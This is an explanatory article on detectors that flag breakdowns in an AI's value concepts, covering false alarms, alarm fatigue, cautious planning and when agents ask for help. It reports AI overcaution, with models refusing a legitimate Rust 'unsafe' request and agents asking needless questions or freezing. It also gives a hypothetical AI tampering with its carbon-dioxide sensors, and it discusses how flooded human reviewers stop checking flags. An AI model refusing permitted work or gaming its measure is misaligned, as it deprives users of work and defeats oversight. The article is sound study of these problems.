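# False alarms, alarm fatigue and paralysis in detectors that flag when an AI's value concepts break down

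## What a splintering detector does and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI system that acts on human values relies on approximations of them. Its developers give it examples of harm, consent or fairness, and it learns a concept that fits them. Eventually it meets a case that the examples did not settle, and the concept gives no clear answer or gives two conflicting ones. A splintering detector is any mechanism that flags such cases so that the system stops, acts more cautiously or asks a person. The term "splintering" comes from the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong.

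### How a value concept splinters

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, opens with the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and everything else that people meant by death came with it: the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Heart surgery changed this, because a transplant patient's heart stops and the patient may be out of bed the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Medicine has since adopted brain death as the definition, which would have to change again if doctors learned to repair or rebuild brains.

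The old definition was reasonable when people adopted it because it picked out features that always occurred together. Franklin and colleagues think nearly all human concepts, except mathematical ones, are built this way. A concept splinters when its features stop occurring together, so that several incompatible ways of applying it all fit the old cases. Defining death as "the heart has stopped" or as "the brain has stopped for good" led to the same conclusion for practically every patient in 1850, but the two definitions lead to opposite conclusions for the patient on the operating table.

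A concept can also splinter without any new event in the world, because someone describes the world more finely. Armstrong's example is an ancient Greek machine that Homer has programmed to increase people's honor. Homer's contemporaries probably thought of honor as one thing. We now see in it reputation, personal integrity, chastity, a right to precedence and a readiness to take revenge, and the machine would have to choose among them. Physics has a milder example. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike, but the later van der Waals equations account for the size of the molecules, so "a litre of gas" splits into a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, which behave slightly differently.

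Extra detail is often harmless. It splinters a concept only if different ways of applying the concept lead to different verdicts on cases that can arise. Armstrong's formal definition does not capture this distinction well, because its first version counts a single odd object as splintering.

The break can also happen because the AI gains new abilities. Franklin and colleagues imagine a system tasked with lowering carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. While the system cannot touch the sensors, lowering carbon dioxide and lowering the readings amount to the same goal. Once it can tamper with the sensors, it can lower the readings without lowering carbon dioxide.

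### What Armstrong wanted the detector for

Some AI designs already have caution built in. Armstrong objected that the designer sets the degree of caution in advance as a number, which doesn't indicate when caution is needed. A splintering concept provides that information. The system can go ahead as long as every reasonable way of extending the concept recommends the same action. It should become conservative when the extensions start to disagree, and very conservative when they disagree a lot.

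He proposed asking for human feedback at the same moments. A person's answer is slow and expensive compared with almost everything else an AI system uses, so it makes sense to ask when the answer would settle a choice between plausible interpretations. A good human assistant does much the same, handling routine matters alone and asking when unsure.

Asking people doesn't always help, though. Sometimes they know what they want and have only failed to spell it out. Any surgeon, for example, could correct the police AI in a sentence. But sometimes people have no answer themselves, as with whether a being with no continuous sense of identity would count as happy. Armstrong thinks there is no answer to discover here and that people will have to choose one. A reviewer who gets a flag about such a question has no better answer than the machine.

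A reader of Armstrong's proposal objected that measures of uncertainty are good at suppressing many kinds of failure but won't catch every dangerous situation. Armstrong replied that he saw detection as a matter of degree, and as one part of a process for navigating these situations. A level of suspicion doesn't stop anything by itself, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags.

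Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, show what a graded score can look like, although they work with tables of data and images of handwritten digits, not values. They train a set of models that perform about equally well, make small changes to each case, and measure how far the predictions agree. In their example, a university has ten equally good admissions models. All ten accept Alice, but only five accept Mike. Mary's grade average is 0.01 higher than Mike's, and all ten accept her. A check on Mary alone would show perfect agreement, even though the models split evenly on Mike. The method ranks cases by ambiguity, and the user decides how far down the list the models should abstain. The ranking depends on the chosen models, so a different set could flag other applicants.

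### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A detector can miss a real breakdown of a concept, or it can raise a false alarm in a situation where acting would have been fine. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of the senses, explains why no threshold removes both errors. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on lapses of attention, gives the simplest version. Every situation produces some amount of evidence on a single scale, and the observer answers "present" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Real signals tend to produce more evidence than noise does, but both vary, so they overlap. *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* explains that this overlap causes the errors, because some noise lands above the threshold and some real signals fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

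The hit rate, which other fields call sensitivity or recall, is the share of real breakdowns that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that it flags. The base rate is the share of all situations that are real breakdowns. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flags that mark real breakdowns.

People easily confuse a low false alarm rate with high precision. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the false alarm rate as the probability of an alarm given that no intrusion has taken place. The person who reads the alarms needs to know the precision, which is the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. Unlike the false alarm rate, precision depends on the base rate of intrusions.

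### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a value concept breaks down in 5 of them. The detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These numbers are illustrative.

On an average day, the detector flags 4.5 of the 5 real breakdowns. It also flags 5% of the 9,995 harmless decisions, which adds about 500 false alarms. Reviewers therefore receive about 504 flags, and the detector's precision, the share of flags that are real breakdowns, is about 0.9%.

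A better hit rate would hardly change this. A detector that caught all 5 breakdowns would still have a precision of only 1%, because the harmless decisions outnumber the real breakdowns by about 2,000 to 1 and the false alarms come from that larger pile. In general, with h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate:

precision = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

For one flag in ten to be real (10% precision) at the same hit rate, the detector could raise only about 40 false alarms a day, so its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%. For half of the flags to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.045%.

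The same detector's precision rises to almost 49% if the base rate is higher, with 500 real breakdowns in 10,000 decisions. A developer who measures precision on a test set full of hard cases will therefore get a higher figure than in ordinary use.

Computer security researchers ran into this arithmetic early. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that useful intrusion detection needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high hit rate. Erbacher wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the field still had no clear idea how low that rate had to be. Axelsson's example was a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test catches every case, only about one positive result in a hundred belongs to a sick person. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised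 Learning* (2022) repeats the example and reports that its detector of malicious commands produced far more false positives than the researchers had expected, which they later traced to the base rate.

Moving the threshold cannot fix the detector in the example. Suppose the evidence from real breakdowns and the evidence from harmless decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to give the example's 90% and 5%. Other thresholds would then give the following results for the same 10,000 decisions.

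| Threshold | Hit rate | Misses per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.05 | about 2,740 | 0.2% |
| As in the example | 90% | 0.5 | about 500 | 0.9% |
| High | about 55% | about 2.3 | about 25 | 10% |

With the low threshold, the detector misses about one breakdown every three weeks but stops more than a quarter of all harmless work. With the high threshold, it raises few enough flags for reviewers to read properly but misses more than two breakdowns a day. The choice of row depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better detector, whose evidence separates breakdowns from harmless work more cleanly.

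### A flag for contested values, measured

Real detectors of value breakdown are hard to place in such a table because nobody has a list of true breakdowns to score them against. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, gave them to twelve language models, and scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored each value. They measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. Much like Armstrong, they reason that where written principles leave room for interpretation, models that learned from the same principles will interpret them differently.

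The number of flags depends heavily on how strict the rule is. Flagging every request on which at least one pair of models disagreed significantly would flag more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, or about three-quarters, while requiring significant disagreement across most of the models would flag some 70,000, or about a quarter.

Zhang and colleagues used three AI models as judges to check the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's published specification of how its models should behave. All five models failed on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly. If a failure by all five counts as a real breakdown, flagging strong disagreement has a precision of 5.1%, against a base rate of 1.1%. That definition is rough, though the paper's close reading of individual cases partly supports it. The flag is a real signal, but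 about nineteen in twenty flags would be false alarms. The base rate is also inflated, because every request in the pool was written to provoke a conflict.

The figures also depend on the judges, any two of whom agreed on only 67% to 77% of the answers. Among the requests with the highest disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote of the judges, and on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. The same flags therefore look about five times as precise when a single objection counts as a breakdown.

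The signal also misses things. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. According to the paper, this breached the specification's principle that no topic is off limits. Because the models agreed, a detector that relied on disagreement would not have flagged the refusals.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) reports a similar pattern of false alarms in a preliminary test on 600 cases, which aimed to detect disagreement among human annotators. Flagging every case in which AI agents reasoned differently gave a high hit rate but lower precision, because the agents often reasoned differently about cases where people did not disagree much. Also considering whether the agents reached different conclusions gave a better balance between hit rate and precision.

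### What too many flags cost

A false alarm holds back the AI and adds work for the reviewer. The harm from paralysis is the value lost when an AI stops, avoids something or asks where acting would have been fine. Zhang and colleagues found a small example in programming. A user asked for a snippet of code with "unsafe" types in Rust, where the word names a standard and legitimate feature. Several of the larger models refused, while smaller ones did not treat the request as a problem.

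The longer an agent's task, the more likely a false alarm will interrupt it. If each step carries an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless twenty-step task has only a 36% chance of finishing without an interruption. At 0.4% per step, the chance is 92%.

If the flags go to people, the danger is that they will get into the habit of approving flagged items without examining them. At two minutes each, the 504 flags in the example would take one person about seventeen hours a day. A reviewer who approved them all unread would be right more than 99% of the time and, on an ordinary day, would be impossible to tell from a careful one, but would let through every breakdown the detector had caught.

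Researchers have studied this problem in hospitals as alarm fatigue, in which staff exposed to many alarms that need no response react more slowly or weakly to later ones, or not at all. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition, though most described something like this, including sensory overload and emotional strain. It also describes the "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms wear down trust until staff disregard a genuine one.

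Alarms can cause fatigue even when they are correct. In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) use the international standard for medical alarms' idea of a non-actionable alarm, one that calls for no response whether or not it is technically correct. A splintering detector will produce these too. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system only has to keep an operating room booked until the evening, and it flags that "alive" has become unclear for a patient whose heart the surgeons have stopped. The concept has splintered, but the booking is the same whether or not the patient counts as alive.

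*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* concludes that it is better to generate more false positives and have analysts sift through them than to risk missing a real attack. This advice is sound if analysts stay equally careful as the number of flags grows. If they don't, each extra flag lowers the reviewer catch rate, the share of real problems shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops, and a more sensitive detector can let more disasters through. It is also uncertain whether the damage reverses when there are fewer flags. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether cutting non-actionable alarms reduces fatigue in intensive care. Hospital wards, control rooms, security teams and the makers of coding agents all need to know at what volume and precision additional flags begin to cause more misses than they prevent, and how much useful work the system has lost by then.

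## Agents that freeze, avoid or ask when a value concept becomes unclear

An AI can't react to a concept breakdown until someone defines what counts as one. Under a strict definition, a concept has splintered as soon as two ways of extending it disagree about any possible case. Armstrong tried this definition on a toy example and found that almost any change in the world counts as splintering.

### One extra object is enough

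In Armstrong's formalism, a model of the world consists of features (such as color or temperature), environments (the combinations of features that can occur) and probabilities for predicting some features from others. A new model refines an older one if it covers everything the older one did and predicts at least as well. The older model may come with a reward, a number for how good each environment is. Armstrong calls a reward on the refined model a "refactoring" if it gives every old environment the same score as before. There are usually many refactorings, and they can score new environments differently.

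His example, borrowed from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a factory that sorts two kinds of objects. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark and contain palladium. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that do glow and contain vanadium. The first model records only color and texture, and the reward is one point per red object. A finer model also records shape and glow. With these added, counting cubes, smooth objects or objects that don't glow gives the same total as counting red ones, and so does any weighted average of the four counts. These refactorings of the reward agree on every object that exists, so nothing has splintered. They still agree if a few rubes are reddish purple and a few bleggs bluish purple, as long as the color-based reward counts both red and reddish-purple objects.

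Armstrong then adds one furry red cube to a world of a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. Counting red objects now gives one more point than counting smooth ones, so by the strict definition the reward has splintered.

An ordinary object causes the same problem. Suppose the new object is a normal rube with palladium inside. One refactoring counts all red objects, and another counts all red objects except this one. Both match the old reward on every old case but disagree about the new rube. Refactorings can also disagree when no new object arrives and the factory merely runs a few seconds longer than it did in training, because one could count rubes only up to the moment training ended. A detector built on this definition would catch every real breakdown, but it would also flag every ordinary new case.

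Armstrong's fix considers only "natural" refactorings, those that a simple rule on the features can express. "Count the red objects" qualifies, but "count the red objects except that one" does not. His companion note, *technical model refinement formalism*, defines a reward as splintered when it has no unique natural refactoring. He admits that the definition relies on vague words such as "simply" and "approximately equal", and suggests measuring degrees of naturalness and splintering instead of giving a yes or no, but does not say how to calculate them. The choice of features also affects the answer. If a model records temperature as the difference from standard temperature, "only at standard temperature" is a very simple rule, but it looks contrived in a model that records plain temperature.

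Dropping unnatural refactorings can make a detector miss real ambiguities. A reader of Armstrong's post imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave these two alone, but the naturalness rule would discard "sort every rube except the one in the case" as contrived. A detector that followed the rule would flag no ambiguity, and the robot would sort the exhibits.

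A graded measure has a similar weakness if it is based on frequency. Counting red objects and counting smooth objects disagree about roughly one object in a trillion, so the score would be practically zero. That is fine when the exception is a furry rube, but not when a police AI meets its first transplant surgeon. A useful score would have to weigh both how often the disagreement occurs and how much it matters.

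A detector can also miss a breakdown if it compares the system's current model only with the previous one. Suppose that in training every red object was a cube, every cube was red, and the system's model recorded only color. When the system moves to a wider world where some red objects are balls, it goes on counting red objects because its model has no other feature to count. Later its model gains a feature for shape, and counting red objects is still the natural continuation of what it was already doing. Neither step looks like a breakdown. But "count red objects" and "count cubes" fit the training environment equally well, and the designer may have meant either. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the model of the training environment, not with the previous one.

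### A penalty for everything unfamiliar

Armstrong also considered rewarding the AI for keeping the world similar to its training environment, because he worried about features that never varied in training. For example, an AI that learns to tell happy humans from sad ones might replace people with cheerful humanoid robots. All of its training examples, happy and sad, were human, so its reward doesn't depend on being human.

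His remedy penalizes unfamiliar environments by the logarithm of their probability under the training model. An environment with a probability of one in a thousand costs about 7 points, one in a million costs about 14, and one that the model considers impossible costs infinitely many unless the designer sets a cap. With R for the training reward and Q(e) for the probability of environment e, the new reward is:

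(max R − R) × log Q(e)

The result is never positive, so the AI does best by raising it to zero. The formula is flawed even for its intended purpose, because the penalty disappears when R reaches its maximum, no matter how strange the world has become. Armstrong offers it as one of many possible versions.

He thinks such a reward is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If time is among the features, every moment after the end of training is unfamiliar, and the AI is penalized whatever it does. If the people in the training data happened to share some feature, the reward also penalizes everyone who lacks that feature.

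Armstrong suggests two ways to loosen it. Designers can add examples, such as robots labeled as the wrong answer, so that the training reward covers the difference. They can also exempt particular features. Time could be allowed to change freely, and a medical AI trained on healthy people could learn that digestion and brain activity don't always occur together and that it should protect the brain. Armstrong warns that each exemption creates new ways to go wrong. Exemptions also require the designer to know already which changes are harmless, and a designer who knew that for every change would have little need for a detector.

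Armstrong prefers caution in proportion to splintering over a fixed penalty. For broad prohibitions such as "avoid slavery", he suggests a loose reading in familiar worlds and a stricter one as the world moves further from training. The AI would have to satisfy a "softmin" of all the natural extensions, a smoothed minimum that gives most weight to the reading with the lowest score. If three readings of "slavery" score a labor contract at 5, 4 and −10, a strict softmin is close to −10. He notes that an earlier method already uses the plain minimum.

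### A robot that plans for the worst reading of its instructions

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward doesn't mention lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive through it if it follows the reward as written.

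They treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume she is a reasonably competent designer, so she is more likely to write a reward if a robot that follows it would behave well, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. In their model, this likelihood rises exponentially with how well the robot behaves, and a number β sets how competent she is assumed to be.

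Bayes' rule then turns the question around. For each candidate true reward w:

P(w | written reward) ∝ exp(β × value under w of the behavior the written reward produces in training) / Z(w) × P(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before anyone looks at Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the rewards Alice could have written, so that a candidate doesn't become more probable just by assigning high reward to every behavior. Computing Z exactly is infeasible because each reward in the sum requires solving a planning problem. The researchers either estimate it from a sample of rewards or treat the training behavior as if the robot had watched an expert demonstrate it β times.

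Lava never occurs in training, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior there. The calculation therefore cannot distinguish them, and it leaves a range of candidate rewards that largely agree about dirt and grass but disagree widely about lava.

The robot then plans for the worst case. It samples candidate reward functions from the spread, finds the lowest score any of them gives each route, and takes the route whose lowest score is highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried choosing the worst candidate once for the whole route and choosing it separately for each step. The stepwise version was much more robust, probably because a single sampled candidate that gives lava a low score is enough to keep the robot off it. It is also more cautious, since it can penalize a route for two doubtful terrains at once even if no single candidate gives both a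 low score.

Whether such a robot freezes or goes around depends on the reference point its worst-case planner uses. The planner needs one because rewards have meaning only relative to one another. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tries to stay where it is when the candidate reward functions disagree strongly. If the reference is the average behavior in training, the robot looks for a route that resembles what it did there. The training reference worked best in a preliminary comparison. The researchers thought this was because their training and test maps were similar, so a familiar kind of route was usually still open.

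The main experiment used grid maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, and 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass in testing. In the easier versions, the robot had an explicit feature for each terrain. In one of these, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed on lava, because one of them gave it the same reading as the target. A robot that took its reward function literally could head for the lava, while the cautious planner went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In the harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers per cell and had no feature for lava. The researchers derived the reward for these versions either from the raw numbers or from a classifier that labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target.

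The cautious planner entered lava less often than the literal one. When it planned from raw numbers, it did almost as well as in the easier versions, but all methods did much worse with the classifier. A planner can only be cautious about differences that show up in its features, and the classifier had no category for lava. It had to label each lava cell as something familiar, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as the target.

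### Harmless ground

The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. A robot that never left its starting cell would score perfectly, so the experiment did not measure how much caution hurts performance.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot loses one point for each dirt cell it crosses. A direct route crosses three dirt cells and one cell of an unknown terrain, and a detour crosses ten dirt cells. Training settled the score for dirt, but the sampled candidates score the unknown terrain anywhere from −20 to +20. The direct route scores −23 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour, which scores −10. If the unknown terrain is lava with a true score of −20, the robot saves 13 points by taking the detour. If it is sand that scores the same as dirt, the direct route would have scored −4, so the robot does 6 points worse by taking the detour.

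The robot treats lava and sand the same way because neither appeared in training, so it has the same information about both. Planning by the average of the candidate rewards would reverse the error, because unknown terrain would average zero and the robot would drive across both. The robot can tell them apart only with information that the original reward doesn't contain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if nobody had mentioned gold in training. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. Another weakness is that the true reward has to be among the candidates. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue color values, and the candidates were all weighted sums of those values, probably none would match what Alice wants. The candidates could then agree with one another and all be wrong.

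### When a robot should ask

Asking also has drawbacks, so the robot needs a rule for when to do it. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, a system that asks just often enough to reach a success rate the user chooses. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

A language model first proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. These probabilities may be badly off, so the system doesn't assume they are accurate.

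Instead, the researchers collect calibration cases, which are scenarios where they know the correct option. For each one, they record the shortfall, which is one minus the probability the model gave the correct option. They rank the shortfalls from smallest to largest and choose one as the cutoff. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, the basic rule takes the 341st. If that shortfall is 0.8, then in a new scenario the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

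This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the set contains the correct option in at least 85% of new scenarios, provided they come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the person always picks the correct option when it is in the set, the robot also completes at least 85% of its tasks. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular calibration cases they collected. The model's confidence doesn't need to be accurate, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 favored the options labeled D and E, and it still reached the target because the robot asked more often.

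Tasks with several steps need an adjustment, since each action changes what the robot sees next. The researchers calibrate on whole sequences and score each one by the model's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step. Longer tasks have more chances for a low-confidence step, which lowers the confidence required to keep an option, so the robot tends to ask more often at every step.

One test of KnowNo used a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the instructions revealed. The target success rate was 75%. In 50 trials, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, asking for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. With a simpler rule, which added options until their combined confidence passed a cutoff, it completed 72% and asked at 72% of the steps, with at least one request in every trial. Without help, it completed 38%.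 In simulation, KnowNo came closer to its target than the alternatives and cut requests for help by up to 24% at some success levels.

The robot therefore interrupted its user in nearly every task to get three-quarters of them right. Many of these questions were necessary because the instructions were deliberately incomplete. But the robot's unaided plan was right in 41% of the trials, so if the unaided runs are typical, in at least a third of all trials it must have asked when its first choice would have been correct. Some of these questions were still useful, because a guess between two equally likely foods is right half the time, and a rule based on the model's own confidence cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge.

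### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on new scenarios coming from the same source as the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues state this assumption, but splintering breaks it because the calibration cases were collected while the concept's features still occurred together. Suppose the calibration kitchens contained only plain plastic and plain metal bowls, and a new one has a plastic bowl with a thin metal rim. The method doesn't compare the new bowl with the old ones. The model may give "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" a probability of 0.95, which leaves only one option, so the robot doesn't ask.

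The guarantee is also an average over all decisions. The agent in the earlier example makes 10,000 decisions a day and meets 5 real breakdowns. A success rate of 85% allows 1,500 failures a day, so the agent could mishandle all 5 breakdowns and still meet its target, even if the calibration cases had included breakdowns at their usual rate.

The number of calibration cases limits how low the target error rate can go. With N cases, the basic rule cannot guarantee an error rate below 1 in N + 1 unless it keeps every option, which makes the robot ask every time. With 400 cases, the limit is about 0.25%, or 25 failures in 10,000 decisions. To allow no more than 5, the developers would need at least 1,999 cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step cases, so labeling 2,000 is feasible, but the developers would need a new batch every time the source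 of scenarios changed.

Calibration also requires correct answers. When people themselves have no settled answer, as with some of Armstrong's splintered concepts, nobody can label the case. The researchers add that the robot can fail if its sensors or grip fail, and that the person has to help faithfully. They leave human error for future work, though how reviewers tire matters a good deal for setting the threshold.

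### Asking when a mistake is permanent

An 85% success rate is acceptable for sorting toy food, where mistakes can be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose mistakes may be irreparable. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. It never learns the probabilities, only what the mentor would do in the rounds when it asks.

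The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. The researchers want total regret to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. They want the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to do the same, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

An agent can learn from a question only if it can apply the answer to similar situations. The key assumption, local generalization, is that the harm from using the mentor's action for one situation in another is at most a constant L times the distance between the two, so it is small when the situations are similar.

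Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question shrinks to zero, then in some environments regret approaches 1, the worst possible value. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other slightly risky, and learning the answer for one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose the agent faces a million rounds spread evenly over 10,000 sections, asks 1,000 questions, and L is 1. In at least 9,000 sections it never asks, so it has to guess, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per round, so over the million rounds the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about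 1 in 77,000. One question per section would solve this case, but the environment in the proof always has more sections than the agent has questions.

The second result is positive but needs more assumptions. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how hard it is to learn when an adversary picks the situations, or it has finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement, and the situations come from distributions that don't concentrate on a few points.

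Under these conditions, the researchers' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates the weights by asking the mentor in a small, random share of rounds. In other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has recommended the same one in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise it asks. The learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. The check is a kind of splintering detector, with a threshold on how far a new situation may be from the familiar ones.

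Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the share of rounds with a question both go to zero. The speed depends on n, the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T rounds, and the bound on the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds, this gives:

| Dimensions of a situation | Bound on regret | Bound on share of rounds with a question |
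|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

The table shows upper limits, and the algorithm may do much better in practice. But for an agent that describes its situation with hundreds of numbers, the theorem guarantees almost nothing within a million rounds. Even with ten numbers, halving the bound on regret would take about two million times as many rounds. The theorem does show that, under its assumptions, an agent can in principle become both safe and self-sufficient.

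Local generalization, the assumption that similar cases call for similar actions, is less likely to hold when a concept splinters. A body in a morgue and a patient in heart surgery look alike on many measurements but call for opposite treatment. The theorem only needs the assumption to hold under some description of situations, and the agent doesn't have to know which one. But when a concept splinters, the description in use often lacks the feature that now matters. Without local generalization or a substitute for it, the guarantee is impossible even for a simple class of policies. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the mentor's action is fatal.

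The theorem also assumes an idealized mentor who follows a fixed policy, never tires and always has an answer. The agent's performance can only approach the mentor's, so an agent with a careless mentor will be careless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost always safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. The model counts questions but assigns no penalty to them, so it ignores the harm that waiting for an answer can cause, for example when a patient is bleeding or a market is about to close.

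The original model also compares agent and mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't cover actions that lead the agent somewhere the mentor would never have gone. The original work left that case as an open problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) solves a version of it. The agent moves through an environment that is never reset and where some actions are irreversible. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of time steps, so the average of each per step goes to zero.

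### How often language-model agents ask

The robot and the agent in the theorem follow explicit rules for when to ask. Today's language-model agents mostly decide for themselves, and several recent benchmarks test how well they do so by giving them instructions that are ambiguous or missing details. These cases are easier to handle than a splintered value, because the user knows the answer and has only failed to mention it. An agent that doesn't notice a missing detail is unlikely to notice that "consent" no longer has a single meaning.

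Some models ask much more readily than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the session's actions for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, so much of the work was already done before the user could correct a wrong guess.

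Asking more often brings needless questions. *LHAW* (2026), the source of these tasks, used a language model to judge agents' questions to a simulated user. The judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. The Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little, doing so in 31% of such trials. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26% of such trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Harder tasks may partly explain the increase, since they are more likely both to fail and to need several questions.

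Even stronger models often fail to ask questions when they need to. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) damaged the descriptions of tasks in simulated environments and let agents ask for the missing requirements. In the ScienceWorld environment, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with the full description and failed with the damaged one in 62 matched pairs of episodes. It asked no questions in 59 of those 62 failures. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, measures the share of necessary information that the agent asks for (hit rate) and the share of its questions that concern something necessary (precision). The agents worded their questions almost perfectly but frequently failed to recognize that they needed to ask one.

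*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests some of the most recent models with simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions asked by all the models, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Counted as flags for missing requirements, the questions have a precision of 24%. This may be a little unfair to the models, because users sometimes want a confirmation. When a user asked to review an action first, the agents asked in 78% of runs, compared with 16% when the user told them to act.

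An agent can complete a task without asking a question it needed to ask. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined successful runs by agents that choose an item on a website for a user, to see whether the agent had enough information to know which item the user meant. At least two plausible readings that required different choices were still open in 20 of 23 successes for a model called Terra and 18 of 21 for Gemini. Each model received a clarifying reply before choosing in only one success. Most of the successes were therefore correct guesses. A developer who tracked only completed tasks would conclude that these models had little need to ask, although a similar guess about a splintered value could be wrong and harmful.

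A user's answer can also make things worse. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with a conflicting answer averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed.

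## Bedside monitors in hospitals

A detector that sends its flags to a person depends on how well that person handles them. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues assumes a mentor who never tires, but the nurses who answer hospital monitors work long shifts and hear alarms throughout. Hospitals have used these monitors since the late 1960s, and researchers have since counted the alarms, judged which were real and filmed how nurses respond.

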